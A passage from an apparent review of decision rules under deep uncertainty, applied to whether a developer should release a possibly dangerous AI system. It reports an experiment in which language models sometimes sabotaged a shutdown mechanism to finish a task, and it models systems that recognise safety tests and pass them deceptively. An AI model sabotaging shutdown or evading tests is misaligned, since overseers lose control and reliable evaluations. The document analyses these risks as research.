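Minimax regret can also reverse a plan without new evidence, because options disappear as time passes. Halpern and Leung use this to explain procrastination. A student has an exam in two days, which may be easy or hard. With numbers that fit their conditions, studying on both days is worth 0 if the exam is easy and 10 if it is hard. Playing today and studying tomorrow is worth 4 in either case, and playing on both days is worth 7 if the exam is easy and 2 if it is hard. The largest regrets are 7, 6 and 8, so the student plays today and plans to study tomorrow. The next day, studying on both days is no longer possible, so the largest regret is 3 for studying and 2 for playing, and the student plays again.

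Tomorrow, the student can no longer study on both days. If the student compares only the two remaining plans, the largest regret is 3 for studying and 2 for playing, so the student plays again. If the student still measures regret against the lost option, the largest regret is 6 for studying and 8 for playing, as before, so the student studies. A developer who keeps postponing a safety fix could be making the same mistake. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options in the comparison prevents every reversal of this kind as long as the decision maker learns nothing new.

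When the decision maker does learn something, keeping the lost options is still necessary but no longer enough. In a second version, the student finds out after the first day whether the exam is hard, and either way prefers to play again despite having planned to study. Halpern and Leung give a condition on beliefs that rules out this reversal. It resembles rectangularity, and they acknowledge that people's beliefs often don't satisfy such conditions.

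They also propose a better way to learn, called *likelihood updating*. Each prior carries a weight, which falls if the prior predicted the evidence badly, and the decision maker multiplies the expected regret under each prior by its weight. Suppose a coin's bias is somewhere between 25% and 75%. Updating each prior separately leaves this range unchanged even after 100 tosses. With likelihood updating, after 50 heads in 100 tosses, a bias of 25% has less than a millionth of the weight of a fair coin.

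Likelihood updating works well in the release example, starting from every possible prior with equal weight.

| How the developer decides | After a clean result | After a flag | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the minimax-regret plan | Full release 29.7%, restricted 70.3% | Withhold | 35.3 |
| Recalculates with likelihood updating | Full release 21.9%, restricted 78.1% | Withhold 87.2%, restricted 12.8% | 37.4 |
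| Recalculates, updating each prior separately | Restricted 71.4%, withhold 28.6% | Restricted 71.4%, withhold 28.6% | 57.1 |

The developer still departs from the plan, but doing so is only 2.1 worse than following it. Without randomising, the developer follows the plan, since recalculating still leads to restricted release after a clean result and withholding after a flag.

A *sophisticated* agent instead predicts what it will want to do later and considers only plans that it will actually carry out. The student would see that "play, then study" is not a real option. This avoids surprises, but it doesn't recover the value of the abandoned plan. A sophisticated developer who expected to ignore the flag would not pay for the test.

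### Judging each result separately

Lim and Park build sophistication into the rule itself. The decision maker states in advance a set of beliefs *Q*_y to use after each result *y*, along with a single probability *P*(*y*) for each result. The maximin version of their rule picks the plan that achieves

max over δ of Σ_y *P*(*y*) × { min over π in *Q*_y of E_π[*w*(δ(*y*), *s*)] }

and another version does the same with regret. As in the Bayesian proof, each term depends on only one result, so the best plan is also best after every result. The sets don't have to come from updating a prior. They could be confidence intervals, for example. The probabilities of the results affect how much a test is worth, but not which act is best after it, provided that every plan is allowed.

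With confidence intervals, the regret version selects treatment 1 in Stoye's example and adopts the policy in the example with two studies. Stoye's rule minimizes the maximum regret over all states when a fair coin assigns the patients, but the regret version is not guaranteed to do so.

The stated sets also need not agree with one another. Suppose a developer puts the probability of danger at 0.5% to 8% after a clean result and 50% to 95% after a flag. Both versions of the rule select restricted release after a clean result and withholding after a flag. But given the test's error rates, the first range corresponds to a prior between 4% and 44%, and the second to a prior between 10% and 68%. A Bayesian would call this incoherent, though a cautious regulator might accept it because the mismatch makes the developer more pessimistic after a flag than a single range of priors would.

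### A threshold published before testing

Lim and Park's approach best suits a safety threshold that a developer publishes before testing. For each possible result, the developer can publish the range of probabilities the result would support and the act that follows from that range. Outsiders can then check the entry for a flag without knowing the entry for a clean result. The minimax-regret plan is harder to defend in public because it involves a lottery and an implied prior that nobody holds.

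The published ranges have to bind the developer. Otherwise, a developer who sees a flag can decide that the upper range was too pessimistic, and has the most incentive to do so when a release is worth the most. A regulator could let the developer depart from the published act only by choosing a more cautious one. In the release example, withholding after a clean result would give up 60 if the system is sound but prevent a loss of 80 if the system is dangerous and had recognised the test.

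## How each rule treats a rare catastrophe

In the release example, fully releasing a dangerous system does ten times as much harm as fully releasing a sound one does good. Both the harm from an AI catastrophe and the benefits of a sound system could be far greater than the example assumes. Changing these numbers one at a time shows how each affects the choice made under each rule.

### A larger harm, then larger benefits

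The table gives the choices without a safety test under two separate changes to the example. The first change raises the loss from full release of a dangerous system from 1000 to 1,000,000. The second keeps the original harms and multiplies the benefits of both kinds of release by 100.

| Version | Full release (sound, dangerous) | Restricted release (sound, dangerous) | Maximin | Minimax regret without randomising | Minimax regret with randomising | Bayes rule picks full release if *p* is |
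|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, −1000 | 60, −80 | Withhold | Restricted release | Restricted 5/7, withhold 2/7 | below 4.2% |
| Larger harm | 100, −1,000,000 | 60, −80 | Withhold | Restricted release | Restricted 5/7, withhold 2/7 | below 0.004% |
| Larger benefits | 10,000, −1000 | 6,000, −80 | Withhold | Full release | Full 80%, restricted 20% | below 81.3% |

The larger harm doesn't change the choice under maximin or minimax regret. Full release already had the worst payoff and the largest regret, so making it worse doesn't affect the choice between the other two acts. A developer can therefore use either rule to reject full release without knowing exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. A Bayesian now chooses full release only if 40(1 − *p*) exceeds 999,920*p*, so the threshold for *p* falls to about 1 in 25,000.

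With the original safety test, the larger harm from full release makes the minimax-regret plan more cautious after a clean result but more lenient after a flag. The developer no longer releases fully after a clean result, and after a flag chooses restricted release 49% of the time instead of always withholding. Occasional full release used to reduce the regret of holding back a sound system, but it is now too dangerous. Restricted release after a flag has become the least harmful way to reduce that regret.

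More worryingly, the larger benefits lead minimax regret to select full release. If the system is sound, restricted release now has a regret of 4,000 and withholding 10,000, while the largest regret of full release is still 1,000. The rule would select full release even if the probability of danger were 90%, when full release would have an expected payoff of 100 and restricted release 528. Any multiple of the original benefits above 25 would lead to the same choice.

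Minimax regret compares the sizes of the possible mistakes and ignores their probabilities, so it guards against forgone benefit as much as against disaster. A developer who wants to release can make the rule favor release by claiming a large enough benefit. Maximin still recommends withholding, which gives up a benefit of 6,000 to avoid a loss of 80. Sunstein's conditions exclude this kind of case.

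### Small errors in small probabilities

A Bayes rule does take account of how likely the danger is, but with the larger harm it favours full release only if the probability is below 1 in 25,000. A developer who believes it is 1 in 100,000 releases fully. If a better-informed estimate would be 1 in 1000, full release has an expected payoff of about −900, 960 less than restricted release. The developer's estimate was wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, whereas in the original example an error of eight percentage points reduced the expected payoff by 56.

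Experience is unlikely to correct such an error in time. Under the Jeffreys forecast, 12 sound systems in a row brought the probability of danger below the original threshold. Bringing it below the new threshold would take about 12,500.

The size of the harm can be just as hard to estimate, particularly if its distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives an example from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates a 90% probability that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause between two and five degrees of warming, which leaves about 5% for more than five degrees. A normal distribution would leave little chance of more than six degrees, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten can exceed 1%.

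Suppose the harm from fully releasing a dangerous system is at least 100 and exceeds *x* with probability (100/*x*)^*a*. The expected harm is then 100*a*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| *a* | Median harm | Expected harm | Full release is best if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 187 | 1000 | below 4.2% |
| 1.01 | 199 | 10,100 | below 0.4% |
| 1 | 200 | Infinite | 0 |

The typical catastrophe is almost the same in all three rows. Expected harm differs tenfold between the top two, but telling them apart with any confidence would take several hundred recorded catastrophes. In the bottom row, expected harm is infinite, so any positive probability of danger rules out full release. If restricted release also had infinite expected harm, expected value could not rank the two options. If the expected benefits were infinite too, the expected payoff would be infinity minus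 infinity, which is undefined.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate policy in his "dismal theorem". Under certain assumptions about uncertainty and risk aversion, the expected loss is infinite, which implies that society should spend almost all its income on prevention. As Phillips-Robins notes, human extinction limits the loss, but the expected loss then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit. With *a* at one half, for example, raising the limit from 1 million to 100 million increases the expected harm from about 20,000 to about 200,000.

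### Cost-benefit analysis without reliable odds

Regulators who have to compare costs and benefits face this problem. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, criticises the almost 20-year-old guidance that US agencies were then using. It called for several scenarios when agencies could not assign probabilities, but did not explain how to construct the scenarios or use the results. Farber worries that agencies will treat catastrophes as a side issue in their analysis because they can't quantify them.

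Among several alternatives, Farber favours *α-maxmin*, which is related to Hurwicz's weighted average of the best and worst cases. An official has to identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how pessimistic to be in balancing them. Politicians and the public can understand these choices, and the value judgements stay with the officials responsible for them.

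In the release example, however, the weight on the worst case works exactly like a probability of danger, so a weight of 5% leads to the same act as a prior of 5%. With the larger harm, the official would have to say whether the weight was above or below 1 in 25,000. The weight would be harder to defend than a probability because no evidence bears on it.

Phillips-Robins thinks agencies should estimate the probabilities anyway, because a policymaker has to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and every choice implies a bet. That is true, but the bet can be very imprecise. With the larger harm, restricted release is the best act for any *p* between 0.004% and 43%. Phillips-Robins also concedes that the numbers can mislead when they rely on tiny probabilities of enormous losses, and would require agencies to support them with a qualitative argument.

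*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce the missing estimates. The method is based on a US government programme that sends insurers a detailed description of an imaginary terrorist attack and asks what the attack would cost them. For AI, one team would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the decisions that led to it. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The organisers would publish the account with the estimates, then repeat the process with a new account.

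If scenario *k* happens λ_k times a year on average and does damage of ξ_k each time, the expected annual loss is the sum of λ_k × ξ_k over all the scenarios. A catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 years and does damage of 1,000,000 adds 100 to this sum, and one that happens once in 500 years and does damage of 20,000 adds 40. An analyst who relies on past events might have only a 20% chance of thinking of each scenario, and would then count 28 of the 140 on average.

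Keeping the two groups apart is sensible because a gripping story can make an event seem more likely than it is. The underwriters are free to give the event a frequency close to zero. A detailed story can also reveal a point where someone could have intervened, which is useful even if the estimates are poor.

But the argument that this process improves the estimates assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that the expected loss is finite. If the underwriters are all ten times too optimistic, further rounds won't correct them. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens, and that overestimates could lead to an unwarranted ban. With the larger harm, the underwriters' answers might easily range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1000. The developer would then have a set of priors whose range includes the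 threshold.

### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

A regulator could instead limit the harm directly. Farber briefly mentions a *reliability constraint*, which keeps the odds of specified bad outcomes below a set level. The developer then picks the best of the remaining acts:

maximise E[*w*(*c*, *s*)] over the acts *c* for which P(catastrophe | *c*) ≤ ε

Suppose a catastrophe is any loss of 1000 or more and the ceiling ε is 1%. Full release is then permissible only if the probability of danger is at most 1%. Promising larger benefits doesn't raise the ceiling, so this rule avoids the main weakness of minimax regret, but real benefits don't raise it either. With the larger benefits and a 5% probability of danger, the developer must choose restricted release and give up an expected 3,754.

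The ceiling also does not account for how far a loss exceeds the cutoff. With the larger harm and a 0.5% probability of danger, it permits full release, even though the expected payoff is about −4,900. A regulator would therefore need lower ceilings for worse catastrophes. Phillips-Robins objects that setting these levels requires numbers, and that anyone who has the numbers might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. The objection is partly right, since a ceiling is no help if nobody can say whether the probability is above it. But a regulator can announce a ceiling before seeing the case, and can require the developer to show that even the highest probability in its set of priors does not exceed that ceiling.

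Small risks also accumulate. If 100 developers each make a release with an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%. A regulator who wants to limit the total risk has to divide that limit among the developers.

A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe can also allow a plan but rule out one of its steps once the evidence is in. With a prior of 20% and the original test, releasing fully after a clean result and withholding after a flag has a 2% chance of catastrophe, which is within a ceiling of 2.5%. After a clean result, however, the probability of danger is 2.7%, so the release would exceed the same ceiling. The regulator has to say in advance whether the ceiling applies to the plan or to each act.

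### Robust satisficing

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed *robust decision making* for long-term policy problems in which nobody can defend a single forecast. Analysts simulate each candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, then revise it and repeat. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early study that compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. The analysts measured each policy's regret under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the future. The combination did better than the tax alone when there was at least a moderate probability both of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and returns to scale.

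*Robust satisficing*, the rule usually associated with this method, favours the option that does acceptably well across the widest range of futures. The result depends on what counts as acceptable, which Lempert and colleagues usually take to mean low regret. With the larger benefits and a regret limit of 1000, full release stays within the limit in both states, but restricted release exceeds it if the system is sound. Robust satisficing then has the same problem as minimax regret.

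Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, particularly when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. They argue that a runaway greenhouse effect would still be a catastrophe even if we discovered that nobody could have prevented it and the regret was therefore zero. In the release example, if any loss above 100 is unacceptable, full release fails in all three versions when the system is dangerous. Restricted release and withholding always pass, so the developer can choose between them on other grounds, such as their benefits. But the threshold has to be defensible, because lowering it to 50 would exclude restricted release too.

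A fixed threshold also makes the rule less sensitive to how the developer lists the options. Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the developer picks the act that is best over the largest part of that range. This is Starr's *domain criterion*, a precursor of robust satisficing. It selects restricted release, which is best over 65% of the range. If the developer adds a slightly more cautious form of restricted release, with a payoff of 59 if the system is sound and −67 if it is dangerous, the two forms are best over 33% and 32% of the range, and the criterion selects full release, which is best over 35%. If the developer instead counts the part of the range where the expected payoff is at least 50, both forms of restricted release meet that threshold over 68% of the range and full release over 39%.

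These percentages treat every part of the range as equally important, which looks like assigning a probability distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad take this objection seriously, since the rule is for people who say they have no such distribution. They tentatively reply that a set of priors need not contain one correct member, so measuring its parts is not the same as giving them probabilities. They admit that this reply is harder to apply to futures, because exactly one of them will happen. A developer could avoid using percentages by requiring acceptable results in every future, but then an unacceptable result in one far-fetched future would be enough to rule out an act.

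### Lexical priority

A *lexical* rule gives one aim absolute priority and uses other aims only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that an AI system should give this priority to shutdown instructions. They cite an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

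In one model, an AI assistant has to learn what a person wants from the person's choices. The assistant can carry out a proposed act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either allows the act or switches the assistant off. Suppose the assistant thinks the act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person. Acting and doing nothing both have an expected value of 0, but deferring to someone who always chooses correctly is worth 5. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, deferring is still worth 3. But an assistant that is certain the act is worth 10 expects only 8 from deferring to this person, so it acts without deferring.

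Benavoli and colleagues prove the general result for people whose errors follow a normal distribution. An assistant that is uncertain what the person wants should always defer to a perfectly rational person and sometimes to a fallible one, but an assistant with no uncertainty should never defer to a fallible person. In 1,000 simulations, assistants that used a single best estimate of the person's values never deferred, while those that represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

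They also argue that AI systems should allow for *incomplete preferences*, in which a person ranks neither of two options above the other. Developers often train language models by making people choose between two answers. Someone who has to choose between options she can't compare may answer differently each time, and the assistant will treat the inconsistency as error. If the assistant is also certain about her values, it has a reason not to defer. If people can say that two options are incomparable, the assistant can represent their values with several utility functions, much as a set of priors uses several distributions, and deferring to a rational person is then never dominated.

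In the shutdown case, the assistant's utility is the value of its task plus a bonus γ for obeying the instruction to shut down or keep running. The bonus guarantees obedience only if it exceeds anything the assistant could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 25 is enough for two tasks but not for three, and no finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number. An infinite bonus also fails, because it gives every obedient act infinite value and the assistant can no longer rank them.

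The lexical solution scores each act with a pair of numbers, obedience and task value, and compares task values only when obedience is equal. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no amount of task value can outweigh a loss of obedience. The assistant can still choose between tasks when obedience is equal. The word "requires" in the paper's title is a little strong, since a large enough finite bonus for obedience leads to the same choices whenever the total value of the tasks has a known limit.

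Giving lexical priority to avoiding catastrophe causes difficulty when the assistant is unsure what its acts will do. In the release example, the developer would have to compare the probabilities of catastrophe before anything else. A one-in-a-billion chance of danger would then rule out full release, whatever the benefits. If restricted release had a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe, the developer would have to withhold. And if withholding also carried some remote risk, the decision would depend on which of two tiny probabilities was smaller. Exact ties between estimated probabilities are rare, so the benefits would almost never count.

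Benavoli and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee. They reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than a rule against killing, and that people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. They think broader priorities are harder to apply but not impossible, and leave how to build such a system to future work. Their proof also assumes that the assistant knows which acts obey the instruction. If every useful act had a tiny chance of disabling the off switch, an assistant with this priority would do nothing useful.

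A designer could tell the assistant to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a billion. This makes the assistant useful again, but it brings back the problems of a probability ceiling. The cutoff forbids an act whose probability of catastrophe is just above it while permitting one just below, even if the forbidden act is vastly more beneficial. A sharp cutoff is easier to accept for a shutdown instruction, where obeying usually sacrifices little, than for a release decision, where it could mean giving up the whole benefit of a sound system.

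## When the truth is missing from the list of possibilities

Every rule so far protects only against the states listed as possible. The release example has had two, a sound system and a dangerous one. Suppose there is a third, in which criminals are about to attack hospitals and power stations with their own AI system, and the developer's system is the best defence. Withholding the developer's system then has a payoff of −2000, restricted release −800 because it protects only a few customers, and full release −500 because some attacks still succeed.

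| Act | Sound | Dangerous | Attack | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1000 | −500 | −1000 | 1000 |
| Restricted release | 60 | −80 | −800 | −800 | 300 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −2000 | −2000 | 1500 |

Adding the possibility of an attack changes the choice under maximin, a rule people adopt for its caution, from withholding the system to restricted release. Since the rule ignores probabilities, the choice changes even if the chance of an attack is one in a billion. If the developer may randomise, the maximin plan is full release with probability 59% and restricted release otherwise, which has an expected payoff of −623 in both bad states.

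Without randomising, minimax regret still selects restricted release, but withholding drops from a close second to last of the three. With randomising, the rule used to mix restricted release with withholding, but now selects restricted release 82% of the time and full release 18% of the time.

A Bayes rule is much less sensitive to adding a far-fetched state. If the developer gives the attack a probability of 1 in 10,000, the threshold between restricted release and withholding rises only from 42.86% to 42.94%. But leaving a state out amounts to giving it zero probability, which can lead to a much worse expected payoff. A developer who considers only the original two states, and thinks danger slightly more likely than not, withholds the system. If better-informed probabilities would be 50% for danger and 10% for an attack, withholding has an expected payoff of −200 and restricted release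 −96.

Using a set of priors doesn't help if every prior in it covers the same incomplete list of possibilities. Adding the attack to the list also changes what Gamma-maximin selects from a contamination set around a base prior of 2% for danger, where ε is the distrust of that prior. Without the attack, Gamma-maximin selects full release when ε is below 2.2% and withholding when ε is above 41.7%. Once the attack is added, the threshold for full release rises to 9.4%, and Gamma-maximin never selects withholding.

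### Who writes the list

Decision theory gives almost no guidance on which states to include. Dominitz and Manski argue that this choice requires intelligence, which they describe as a general ability to specify a realistic list of states. They regard solving the formulas for Bayes, maximin or minimax regret as computation, which people have long left to machines. Someone whose list is too short may reject an act as dominated even though it is the best one in a missing state. Someone whose list is too long, whom they call a nihilist, disregards credible information and keeps acts that the evidence should have excluded.

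They admit that "realistic" and "credible" are as vague as "intelligence". They also reject using Occam's razor to make the terms precise, because they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A Bayesian also cannot judge a longer list by how probable the original states remain, since adding any state with positive probability lowers the total probability of the others.

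Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. In a US election poll from May 2024, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters reported a single figure by assuming that these people were like those who responded. Dominitz and Manski prefer to assume only that the two groups differ by at most some stated amount, which gives a range.

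A developer who can see the logs of only 10% of customers has the same problem. If 2% of those customers have had a serious failure, the overall rate could be anything from 0.2% to 90.2%. The range would be just as wide with more customers if the developer could still see the logs of only 10% of them. If the developer can justify assuming that the rate among the other customers is zero to five percentage points higher, the range narrows to between 2% and 6.5%. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the customers, such as why some of them keep their logs private.

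Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems based on current machine learning will be better than people at finding such assumptions. In the published research they examined, machine-learning researchers mostly filled gaps in data by assuming that missing values resembled observed ones, and none used weaker assumptions that yield a range. They also criticise the belief that recording more facts about each person makes this assumption safe. They allow that some future kind of AI may do better.

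The credal language models described earlier show that machine-learning researchers now work with ranges, but those ranges don't reflect what the training data leave out. Mathematics offers a stronger challenge to Dominitz and Manski, who compare computers to an abacus. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their main result once they had given it their accumulated notes. The abacus comparison no longer fits a system that can find a better learning method. But the example doesn't refute Dominitz and Manski's narrower doubt, because Kosoy and Pathak had already fixed the list of hypotheses that the method had to handle.

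### Confident and wrong

In statistics, a model is *misspecified* if no values of its unknown numbers match how the data arise. Suppose a developer believes that an agent fails in either 1% or 10% of its runs, considers the two rates equally likely, and then observes 30 failures in 1,000 runs. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by ten, and each success multiplies them by 10/11. The final odds are about 14 billion to one in favour of 1%, so the developer is practically certain of that rate, although the true rate is about 3%.

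*Relative entropy* measures how badly a model predicts data that come from a different source. If the true rate is 3%, it is 0.013 for the 1% model and 0.037 for the 10% model. Each run shifts the log odds towards the 1% model by the difference, 0.023, on average, so confidence in that model keeps growing with more runs. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near whichever listed model has the smallest relative entropy, even if that model is false.

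Collecting more data therefore does not solve the problem. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that in models with finitely many unknowns, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not. The posterior's uncertainty estimates also become unreliable, because a 95% interval may not contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time.

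If two wrong models are equally close to the truth, the posterior can swing between them forever, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes. In the agent example, this happens when the true failure rate is just under 4%. The developer would be certain that the rate is 1% after 378 failures in 10,000 runs, but certain that it is 10% after 418, with odds above 10²⁰ to one in both cases. A difference of 40 failures could easily arise by chance.

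The developer can catch this error by checking whether any listed model makes the data plausible. Thirty failures in 1,000 runs is more than six standard deviations above the number expected at a 1% failure rate and more than seven below the number expected at 10%, so both models are wrong. Bayes' theorem alone would not reveal this, because it only compares the listed models with one another. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* recommends this kind of check and describes it as non-Bayesian.

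Such a check can't detect a dangerous system that recognises every test and passes. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 20% and the developer repeats the original safety test, assuming independent errors. After five clean results, the calculated probability of danger falls to about 1 in 240,000. These results wouldn't look unusual, because a sound system would produce them 59% of the time.

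The result is different if the developer also gives a 1% probability to a dangerous system that always passes. That probability rises to 2.1% after five clean results and 4.3% after twelve, which is enough to make restricted release better than full release. A sound system should have triggered a false alarm or two by then, so a perfect record is slight evidence that the system evades tests. A developer who had never considered such a system would be almost certain that the tested system was sound.

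Sometimes the posterior doesn't even settle on the closest model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated data by tossing a fair coin for each data point. After heads, they drew a random input between −1 and 1 and an output that was pure noise around zero. After tails, they set both to zero. The best prediction is always zero, and the simplest model on the list predicts this, but every model wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. As data accumulated, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves that predicted badly. They say that whether this happens with real data needs further study.

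Their remedy is to raise the probability of the data to a power between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*, before updating. With 100 data points, their method chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. For the agent that fails in 3% of runs, a rate of 0.1 would reduce the developer's odds from 14 billion to one to about ten to one. The developer would be less overconfident, but 3% would still be missing from the list of possibilities.

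Another approach changes the decision rule. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) proposes a cautious criterion for people who fear that none of their models is correct, so they also consider models outside their list when they rank acts. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) represents this fear by a number ε, and the decision maker allows for the worst model within a relative entropy of ε from each listed one. If ε is at least 0.0132, the models considered around the 1% model include the true rate of 3%, but the developer has to choose ε without knowing that rate.

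This kind of allowance can correct a wrong probability, but it can't add a missing state. If every listed model gives the attack on hospitals zero probability, no finite ε will make that probability positive. Sets of priors built from relative entropy have the same limitation.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, places a weaker requirement on the list of possibilities. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. It is true if the set contains the actual distribution.

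*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that controls a city's traffic lights. Residents make a steady number of leisure trips on average, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and even the lights. A hypothesis can specify the average total without specifying the split, so the algorithm doesn't need a correct model of the residents' tastes.

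The case for such hypotheses is strongest when the world contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob adopts such a strategy, the class Alice assumed doesn't contain his actual strategy. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems can't expect to model all of them completely.

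An infra-Bayesian agent follows Gamma-maximin, and the theory calls a plan's lowest expected payoff over the set its *lower expectation*. The difference lies in how the agent updates. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each member of the set by a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. If *f* gives the payoff of each possible history, the member's value for the plan is

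λ × E_μ[*f*] + *b*

When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from μ and adds to *b* what the plan would have earned in them, an amount that ordinary updating discards.

The earlier bet on two matching coins, which wins 60 or loses 40, illustrates the offset. Let *h* be the unknown probability that the second coin lands heads. The agent plans to bet regardless of how the fair coin lands, and it lands heads. Weighted by the one-half chance of heads, betting now contributes ½(100*h* − 40). The offset is the contribution from the bet the agent would have made after tails, ½(60 − 100*h*). These sum to 10 for every *h*. If the agent refuses to bet, only the offset remains, and it is −20 when *h* is 1. The agent therefore bets as planned, whereas an agent that updates each prior separately would refuse.

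If every hypothesis is a single distribution, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian updating. Aryal and colleagues checked this by giving both kinds of agent the same hypotheses in four simple problems, and the agents got identical results.

### The trap bandit

A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice between options, called arms, whose payoffs the agent learns about by trying them. In Aryal and colleagues' trap bandit, one arm yields 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic payoff of −1000.

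The Bayesian agent had a prior over whether the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and planned for the worse of the two possibilities. Both assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better. The table gives the results for agents that always took the arm with the highest estimated value. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

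| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regret figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull over 100 pulls. At that rate, one pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret, so the cautious agents typically pulled it once. The Bayesian with the bad prior kept pulling the trapped arm until its first catastrophe or the end of the run. An agent that does this has a catastrophe in about 63% of runs, close to the 65% observed.

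Pulling the better arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian avoids it whenever they put the probability of a risky world above 4%. A prior of 10% would have been wrong by 89 percentage points and still led to the cautious choice. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a prior on the wrong side of a threshold, much as the release example does.

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm was better and then avoided it for nearly the whole run. Its regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. If we treat the medians as averages, this cautious agent does better on average than the Bayesian with a 1% prior only if more than roughly 6% of worlds are risky. An agent with no prior can't tell whether that many worlds are risky.

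The experiment also doesn't test what happens when the truth is missing from the agents' lists of possibilities. The designers told both agents that the better arm might be trapped and how bad the trap was, so the Bayesian agent's only mistake was the probability it gave to this hypothesis. If the trap had instead been on the worse arm, a possibility on neither list, the infra-Bayesian agent would have avoided the better arm out of caution and chosen the trapped one.

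Another of their experiments comes closer to the theory's purpose. The chance of a reward can change every round, within 30% to 70% for one arm and 40% to 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a reward, even if the first arm gives rewards more often for a long time. That is sensible if an opponent might be luring it. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted values would also pick the second arm. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors that put all their weight on one extreme combination of values.

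### What an agent can learn with incomplete hypotheses

Kosoy measures a learner against the payoff that an agent who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. If *V* is that guaranteed payoff per round and *N* is the number of rounds, the learner's regret is

*N* × *V* − expected total payoff

Kosoy proves that, under certain linear conditions, this regret grows no faster than the square root of *N*, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on the average regret per round falls to roughly a tenth. The bound holds even if the environment changes its behaviour in response to the learner, as long as it stays within the true set.

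*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends these guarantees to a much wider class of problems, including tasks with several steps. It also shows that such a learner needn't be as pessimistic as plain maximin. Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more detailed than others, and the learner's average payoff approaches the best guarantee that any true hypothesis supports. If the people around a robot are predictably helpful, and a hypothesis on the list describes this, the robot can learn to rely on their help.

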